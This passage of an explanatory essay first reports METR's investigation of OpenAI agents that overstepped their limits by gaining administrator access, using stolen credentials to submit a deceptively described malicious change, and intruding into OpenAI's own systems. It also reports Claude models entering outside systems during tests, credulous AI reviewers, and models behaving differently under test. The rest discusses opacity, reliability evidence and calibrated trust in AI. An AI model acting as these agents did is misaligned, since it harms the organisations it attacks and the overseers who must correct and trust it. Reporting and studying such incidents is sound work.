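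Nobody can be sure that the messages were intact. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of computers that ran the shared store. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the messages much, but can't rule it out. The investigators could have checked if OpenAI had kept a tamper-evident log of everything written to the store, with the latest hash out of the agents' reach.

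OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7 to 13 July, so the investigation left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. It allowed no more than 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and some figures about the size of the data. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they can see where the report marks a redaction.

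### Why AI tools read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 2 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

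The tools made the investigation possible, but they also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The tools also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly.

The AI analysis tools also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The tool that summarised the incident didn't make the deception clear. A second tool suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous"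 in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Investigators who look up a message the model cites would probably see if it was invented, but they could easily miss a message the model left out. Findings that something happened are therefore more reliable than findings that something was rare or absent, such as the finding that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people. Future investigators could have a model from another developer search the same material, or include some transcripts with known misconduct to measure how much their tools miss.

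### Better access for the next investigation

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published proposals for investigating such incidents. Under these proposals, companies would systematically record cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies, so it had reason to expect more.

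According to The Decoder, an investigation should establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address its cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

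The investigation at OpenAI gave METR only part of the access it had asked for.

| Access that METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
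| Training experiments that leave out part of the data, to see whether the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but couldn't establish how training had made them willing to do it. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

Critics object mainly that OpenAI set the terms. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts", though one of his own researchers worked on it. He thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects trade secrets as an excuse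 for limiting access, because investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers have secrets too. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, points out that he can't know whether the incident was unprecedented as long as companies report such incidents voluntarily.

OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent, and it went beyond the original terms by inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more data each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board, so these could also show what agents did when they weren't attacking anyone. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team learned some of the most important things, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the planned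 two days, the published account would have been wrong or incomplete in important ways.

Shlegeris's objection remains, because a company under investigation shouldn't be able to choose which week outsiders examine. METR also admits a conflict of interest. It took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators. It says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

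Anthropic agreed to broader terms after similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July 2026 that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had found these cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, when it was collecting material for METR.

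Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was again reviewing transcripts from its own model family, and it could only find incidents in transcripts that the first scan had flagged. Preparations for an outside investigation had already uncovered a case that Anthropic's own search had missed.

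METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. These terms meet several of the objections to the investigation at OpenAI, but they may not settle what METR can publish. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data for a separate report, in November 2026, on how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions still limited how precisely METR could state its estimates.

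## Can an opaque system be shown to be reliable?

Even with every record it asked for, METR couldn't have followed the calculations inside OpenAI's models from start to finish. The bank and the shop can't do this with their models either. They have to decide whether evidence from outside a model, such as test results and its record in use, is enough to justify relying on it. They should first find out why the system is opaque, because some causes are removable.

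### Which kinds of opacity can design remove?

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes three causes of opacity in machine learning.

| Cause | In the loan system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The bank won't reveal how its model scores people | Publish the details, or let auditors see them in confidence |
| Lack of expertise | The applicant can't read computer code | Explain the decision in plain language, or give her an expert adviser |
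| Scale | The bank's own engineers can't follow the calculation | Use a readable model if one works as well; otherwise, explain parts of the calculation |

Scale is the hardest problem to deal with. Rudin's readable models avoid it for many tabular datasets, but the most capable language models are far too large for anyone to read.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave a more general definition, in which a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they couldn't know all of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide this knowledge into access to each step and the ability to check all the steps in a finite time. Good records can provide access without making it feasible to check every step. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications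 to produce one token. The bank could store every result, but a person checking one per second without sleeping would need about 250 years for a single token.

Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on poor software engineering and argues that programs built from well-designed modules aren't opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, since a programmer who uses a module sees what it does but not how it works. Well-designed code also wouldn't make a neural network much less opaque, because most of what the network has learned is in its weights.

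Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice if its users lack the time or skill to understand it, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They put nearly all models trained on large datasets in both groups. But some of their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle are problems that people could solve. One is that some programs rewrite themselves during operation, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Storing every version would remove this uncertainty. Another is that some layers have no meaning anyone can identify, but research on readable circuits has already identified the meaning of a few such layers in small models.

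Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes between knowing the algorithm that the whole system follows, knowing the code that implements it, and knowing about a particular run on particular data and hardware. A neural network's code may be short enough to read in an afternoon, and a trace can capture a whole run, but nobody can state the algorithm that the network has learned. Designers can therefore make the code and the run transparent for almost any system, if they commit the resources. This is often enough to find a fault, as when the trace of the £90 refund revealed the expired policy without anyone having to understand the model.

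### The argument from past success

Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good reason to believe an opaque system's results. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if it came from a reliable machine, the next is more likely to be good too.

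Durán and Formanek developed the theory for computer simulations. On their account, a scientist who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it has a justified belief, even if she can't check the steps. They add a condition that Goldman didn't impose, which is that she must be able to give reasons for trusting whatever method showed the simulation to be reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons:

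- Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result.
- The history of a technique shows where it has succeeded and failed.
- Experts judge whether the assumptions and the results are plausible.

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other treated the people in each area as a uniform group. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be infected. The agreement is a reason to believe the predicted timing, and the researchers could trace the difference in infections to the assumption of uniform groups. Agreement is weaker evidence when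 models share data. If the bank trains two credit models on the same biased decisions, both may reject the same creditworthy applicants.

Each reason may need a further reason. If a test of the loan model relies on a database of repayments, someone has to show that the database is accurate. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends, and they don't measure how much reliability each source provides. Durán later extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs "most of the time". That definition is far too lenient for many uses, since a refund agent that was right 60% of the time would meet it.

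In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London makes a similar case from medicine. He argues that medicine itself often can't meet the demand that a diagnostic system justify its recommendations as well as be accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers still aren't sure why it works. They have good evidence that both drugs help. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful, so London puts more weight on testing a system carefully for a specific task than on explaining it.

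The comparison with lithium is a persuasive argument for using a system without a full explanation, but not for using one without observation. Doctors regularly measure the level of lithium in a patient's blood, because the dose that works is close to the dose that poisons. Two differences also weaken the comparison. Every lithium tablet contains the same substance, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, while many tests of diagnostic models measure only whether the output matches a label.

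### Objections to relying on past success

Past success is evidence only about similar cases. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software reused a module that had worked well on Ariane 4. The module converted a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5's different flight path pushed the number above that limit, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

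Durán and Formanek accept this limit, claiming only that a reliable process will probably remain reliable in a similar situation. But people have to know which similarities matter. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have shown that horizontal velocity was the important difference. An engineer could have discovered it by reading the code and comparing the permitted range with the planned flight.

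Humphreys raised another problem, which he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. Suppose a face recognition system has correctly identified thousands of suspects and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks such an error can be serious enough for us to stop calling the system reliable. Durán takes this seriously, especially when investigators have no DNA evidence to check the match. He argues that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, the missing support was formal verification, a mathematical check of the module. Looking for the missing support is a sensible way to investigate an accident, but it is much harder to know beforehand which one is missing.

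For many decisions, it is more practical to measure how much harm failures cause as well as how often they happen. A refund agent that makes a £30 mistake in 1% of cases costs the shop an average of 30p per refund. One that makes a £10,000 mistake in 0.01% of cases fails less often but costs an average of £1 per refund.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that computational reliabilism takes too little account of the people who use a system. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen might show the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory was safe. The same output can lead to true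 beliefs in one person and false beliefs in another, so testers should measure the performance of the person and the machine together.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate a system needs depends on what is at stake. Most users can't judge this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do it. The certifiers would need a list of the system's main parts, its important design choices and the problems its developers foresee. This draws on *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024), which argues that assessors need some knowledge of a system's workings to know what errors to expect. Schmidt and Blatt's version of the theory therefore requires some transparency, but not a full explanation of each result.

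Finally, people affected by a system's decision can't learn from its track record why it reached that decision. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, suggest that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow them. A doctor might then have to recommend an operation without being able to explain the reasons for it, and the patient could hardly weigh those reasons against her own priorities.

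One reply is that evidence of reliability was never meant for this question. The bank's success rate gives it a reason to believe the model's estimates, but the applicant wants to know about her own case. Another reply is that the bank can still truthfully tell her that it would have approved her without the second job. This counterfactual doesn't show whether a second job is a good reason to refuse someone who has missed a payment. The bank needs repayment data on people like her to determine that.

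### What do 3,000 successes show?

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing an AI system differs from testing ordinary software. A sorting program has a bug if it puts numbers in the wrong order, but an AI system's accuracy is the proportion of decisions it gets right, so testers have to estimate a rate.

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 3,000 cases and finds no failures. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is

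(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and an agent with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. A test of 3,000 trials with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bound the rate at one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the shop then fixed the fault, it would need new trials to support the same claim, because the earlier ones tested a different version of the agent.

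Longer tasks require a higher success rate per step. If a task has 100 independent steps and the agent succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks, it needs a success rate of 99.99% per step. Showing this by testing individual steps would take about 30,000 steps without a failure. The shop could instead test about 300 complete tasks, which involves the same number of steps but doesn't require them to be independent.

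### What records and explanations add

These calculations rest on assumptions that often fail in practice.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The trials are independent | The 3,000 cases are variations on 30 orders | The test may be worth only 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10% |
| The trials resemble real use | 2% of real requests are of a kind that nobody tested | The failure rate could be as high as about 2.1% |
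| Testers notice every failure | They miss half of them | The bound doubles to 0.2% |
| The system stays the same | The provider replaces the model | The bound applies only to the old version |
| One failed step ruins the task | The agent notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors | It completes about 90% of the 100-step tasks, not 37% |

A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them also breaks the assumption that trials resemble real use.

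Records can show whether many of these assumptions hold. If the shop logs the requests its agent receives, it can compare them with the test cases and find the 2% that nobody tested. It can detect drift by repeating the comparison every month. The model version in each trace shows whether the old test results still apply.

Traces also show whether steps tend to fail together. If every step has a 1% failure rate, the agent could complete anything from 0% to 99% of its 100-step tasks. It would complete none if each task contained exactly one failure, and 99% if all the failures fell in the same 1% of tasks, for instance because a database was offline. The 37% figure depends on the assumption that failures are independent, which the shop can't check from the average failure rate per step.

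Explanations can reveal that a system gives the right answer for the wrong reason, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Good test results can hide this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right about 94.0% of the posts kept aside for testing, but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages on the same subjects. It had relied on features of the posts, such as words in their headers, that had nothing to do with religion. After the researchers removed many of these features, accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the posts, so anyone choosing between the two versions by the original test would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

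More test posts from the same source wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they would have contained the same misleading words. An explanation that listed those words could reveal the problem before anyone collected the web pages. But it would not show how often the classifier would fail on those pages, so the researchers still needed the second test.

### Do records and explanations make a system more reliable?

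Observability and explainability improve reliability only if someone uses them to find a fault, corrects it, and checks that the correction worked. If the bank learns that 11% of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, it has better evidence about its model, but the model will keep making the same errors until someone corrects it.

There is some evidence that this happens. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of the religion classifier to people with no training in machine learning and asked them to remove words that seemed irrelevant. After several rounds of removal and retraining, the classifier did better on the web pages. Existing systems of cooperating agents performed 4.8% to 14.2% better on their tasks after receiving diagnoses from AgenTracer, the small model that looks for the decisive mistake in a trace. The dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia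 model was also found because doctors could read the model.

Other results are less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often fail to reveal a misleading feature that nobody suspects. Language models that read traces often identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure, and an engineer who corrects that step may introduce a new fault. The gains from AgenTracer come from its developers' own benchmark tests, which don't show how much more reliable a shop's agent would become over a year of real use. Records and explanations probably help engineers find some faults, especially visible ones that keep recurring, but how much they help depends on the method and the people who use it.

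### Handlers and practical judgment

Some users have to rely on an opaque system before anyone can collect millions of trials, and they have little time to read an explanation. Two proposals from 2026 address this situation, mainly for military systems.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares an opaque autonomous system to a military dog. A dog's handler can't see into its mind, but learns from long experience what it does well and what might make it misbehave. Wood argues that soldiers should likewise be handlers of AI systems rather than just users. A handler would help train the system and try to trick or break it to learn where it fails. In the field, the handler would decide whether it was safe and lawful to use the system, and would bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong.

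Wood recognises that the comparison is imperfect. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but a fault in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once. An enemy can jam a system's signals or corrupt its training data. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. In one case, a soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, though robots are meant to spare soldiers such risks.

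The proposal usefully makes a particular person responsible and gives that person experience of the system's failures before they matter. But familiarity is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a handler who watches 500 uses has about a 61% chance of never seeing a failure. A software update can also change a system more suddenly than a dog's character changes, making some of the handler's experience obsolete. Wood concedes that trust based on familiarity doesn't always bring the ability to predict, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. He expects explanations to help some handlers and give others a false sense of security, and leaves the question of which effect is stronger to experiments.

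Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves the situation. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. Suppose a commander is defending against an approaching enemy and can make every important decision herself. If the enemy opens a second front, she may have more decisions than she can handle well. She should first look for a predictable system or a colleague to take over some of the work. She should consider giving a task to an opaque system only if neither is available, and she should limit what it may do.

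This rule is meant to stop people from delegating out of convenience and losing their skills. Wood and Rebera imagine a commander's judgment as a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and argue that if she has delegated tasks, she should end the day close to 0. If she has plenty left, she delegated too much. They expect her superiors to take the decision away from her if she isn't fit to make it.

The default is sound, but the meter is a poor guide because nobody can measure how much judgment a person has left, and tired people often fail to notice how tired they are. A commander who plans to end the day near 0 also has nothing in reserve if the system does something unexpected. Under this rule, she would start using an opaque system when she was least able to supervise it.

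Supervision matters most when the system can act by itself. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If a human has to decide what happens next, they can see the mistake in the video. If the same system controls a weapon that fires without approval, there may be no one to stop it.

A commander could avoid part of this problem by making most of the decision before an operation, while she is rested and has the test results in front of her. She could decide which tasks the system may take over, such as intercepting incoming missiles within a fixed area for a fixed time. Under pressure, she would only have to decide whether to switch it on.

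## Do these properties lead people to trust the right systems?

A bank can have excellent evidence about its loan system while its clerks rely on the system for other reasons, such as a well-designed screen or a colleague's recommendation. The evidence protects applicants only if it leads people to rely on the system more when the system is trustworthy and less when it isn't.

### Trust that matches ability

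*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) calls trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it where they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little ignore good advice. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when the machine's ability does, and specificity, meaning it attaches to particular functions and situations.

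Suppose the loan system is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. A clerk who believes it is right 80% of the time is correct on average, but she will trust it too little for the first group and too much for the second. Her belief may also go out of date. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury et al., 2026) concludes that nobody can establish an AI agent's trustworthiness once and for all, so people have to keep recalibrating their trust.

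Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust a system with respect to a "contract", a stated or implied commitment about how it will behave. A clerk might trust the loan system to predict defaults accurately, but not to treat men and women alike. She trusts it to meet a commitment if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy with respect to that commitment if it actually can meet it.

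On one definition, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A clerk who trusts the system because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if someone secretly made its predictions worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the system is good.

This definition suggests an experiment. The bank could measure the clerks' trust, replace the model with a weaker one, and measure their trust again. If their trust stays the same, it didn't depend on the model's quality. The bank should use old applications, so that the experiment doesn't harm any applicants. It also has to give the clerks enough cases, because even an attentive person can't detect a small drop in accuracy from a handful of decisions.

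Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust: seeing that the system reasons sensibly, and having evidence that it behaves well. These correspond roughly to explainability and evaluability. To judge the reasoning, a person must already know what good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease is easy to read, but a reader with no medical knowledge can't tell whether it is good. A person can use evidence about behaviour without this knowledge, but the evidence is no more reliable than the test that produced it.

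### How people judge a system from cues

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people infer it from cues, much as we judge a talkative person in colourful clothes to be outgoing. A cue can be an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate, a crash or a company logo.

In their model, an accurate judgement depends on four things. Suppose the cue is the loan system's error rate for self-employed applicants. The rate has to be relevant, meaning a good indicator of the system's trustworthiness. It also has to be available, so the bank must have measured it and let the clerk see it. The clerk then has to detect it, which she may not do if it is behind a small link at the bottom of the screen, and interpret it correctly, giving it the right weight. Good records and tests help with relevance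 and availability, but even with perfect evidence, the bank can fail to present the rate so that the clerk notices it and interprets it correctly.

A system can also be trustworthy for one person but not another. A diagnostic system that is 85% accurate may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might require 95%. If a system recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, a patient who requires 90% should trust it only if she has light skin. The overall accuracy would mislead patients with either skin tone.

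### Why engineers should aim for trustworthiness

Many researchers justify work on explainability on the grounds that it increases trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments and finds that explanations sometimes increased trust, sometimes had no effect and sometimes reduced it. It gives three possible reasons why an explanation might not increase trust: the person may already trust the system completely, may not understand the explanation, or may learn from it that the system has a fault. In the last case, the explanation is still useful. For example, a clerk who learns how the loan model treats second jobs probably ought to trust it less.

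Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of AI that doesn't generate text or images. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The relationship is real but weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The combined figure doesn't show whether people came to trust good systems more than bad ones, so even a much higher correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that explainability helps people trust the right systems. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of the literature on AI ethics and trust, found that researchers rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

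Kästner and colleagues recommend designing for trustworthiness instead of trust. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing so. Working properly can include being fair, even if the requirements don't mention fairness. An explanation can help meet the second condition by giving the person a reason to believe the system works properly.

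There are practical, moral and long-term arguments for focusing on a system's trustworthiness rather than on users' trust in it. Designers have considerable control over how a system works and what evidence comes with it, but little control over users' earlier experiences or their friends' opinions. A trustworthy system in a court will usually do less harm than an untrustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. And trust in a bad system may collapse when it fails, while a good system can earn trust over time.

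The long-term argument is the weakest because it assumes that people notice failures. The bank never sees most of its wrong refusals, so its clerks could keep trusting a bad model for years. An explanation also provides justification only if it is true, which is why faithfulness tests matter, and a philosopher who accepts a good track record as justification might not require an explanation. But the main recommendation still holds, because a company that aims only for trust can succeed through advertising, which does not help applicants.

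### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think people can trust only other people and institutions, and merely rely on machines. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). We may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but when a shelf collapses, we may be disappointed and can feel betrayed only by whoever put it up. In Baier's view, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, so people can rely on a loan model but can't trust it, because it has no goodwill.

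Jacovi and colleagues partly accept the distinction. They reserve "trust" for machines to which the user attributes intentions, and allow that "reliance" may be the better word for other automation. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust* (2024), which discusses products connected to future 6G networks, predicts that people will trust the organisations that label such products as trustworthy. According to IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, official guidelines disagree about who or what people are supposed to trust, and several name developers and designers.

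The distinction is useful because reliance and trust need different evidence. An applicant would want to know how often the loan model is wrong before relying on it, and whether the bank admits and corrects mistakes, which is close to what Winikoff calls recourse, before trusting the bank. If the bank publishes only its model's accuracy, it gives her no reason to trust it. Most experiments, however, measure whether people follow a system's advice, so their results hold whether this is called reliance or trust.

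### One hundred decisions with the same accuracy

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Suppose clerks make 100 loan decisions with a model that is right 80 times. Each decision is either to approve or to refuse, so overriding the model turns a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one.

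| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 75 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total answers followed | 90 | 96 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 5 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

Without explanations, the clerks get 75 decisions right by following the model and 5 by overriding it. With explanations, they get 78 right by following it and 2 by overriding it. Reliance rises from 90 to 96, so a vendor who measured trust by how often clerks follow the model could truthfully report an improvement. But accuracy stays at 80, which is what the model would achieve alone.

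Explanations also make the errors harder to find. The clerks make 20 errors either way. Without explanations, 5 of these are right answers from the model that the clerks changed, and 15 are wrong answers that they accepted. With explanations, those counts are 2 and 18. If the bank reviews only the cases where clerk and model disagree, it will find 5 errors in 10 cases without explanations, but only 2 errors in 4 cases with them.

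In general, let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of right answers that people follow, and w the share of wrong answers that they follow. Then

final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

In the example, explanations raise a by 3.75 percentage points and w by 15. The gain is 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 points and the loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, so accuracy doesn't change. If explanations raised both shares equally, accuracy would increase whenever the model was right more than half the time. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people have become better at spotting mistakes.

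To make better decisions than the model, clerks also need to know when to override it, and knowing its average accuracy isn't enough for that. A clerk who knows that the model is right 80% of the time, and therefore follows a random 80% of its answers and reverses the rest, will make only 68% of her decisions correctly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she followed every answer.

### What happened in the experiments

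*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The first asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of flats in New York. Some had no model. The others saw a model that used either two or eight features of each flat, with its weights either shown or hidden. All the models made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

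People who could see the weights of a two-feature model of flat prices were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow those predictions significantly more closely on ordinary flats, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The model priced the last two flats, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't.

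The researchers suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that these flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. This supports their suspicion, but someone has to know in advance which cases need a warning.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, questioned earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, because in many of those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one test with deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. The explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI was still more accurate on its own.

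Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the AI's help than people or the AI did alone. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence in its answer. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the 100 loans.

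A study with a language model had a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from photographs and technical data, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received written explanations.

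| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, because people followed the model more often and it was usually right. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there is no sign that explanations helped them recognise bad advice. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, and participants would have done better, on average, by always following the model.

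Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data. The researchers made the final advice equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree, but didn't become more cautious when they saw them disagree. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often a good sign, so it was reasonable to give it some weight. But a developer who displays several verdicts should first check whether agreement between them predicts accuracy.

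Larger reviews support this pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a benefit from AI advice but no additional benefit from explanations.

These experiments are better evidence about reliance than about trust. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people can't show trust when they have nothing to lose. The participants who assessed the used cars received a fixed £2.50, and those who priced flats in the first New York experiment received a fixed $2.50, however well they did. A loan officer who has to answer for mistakes may check more carefully, or may follow the model so that she can blame it.

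### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

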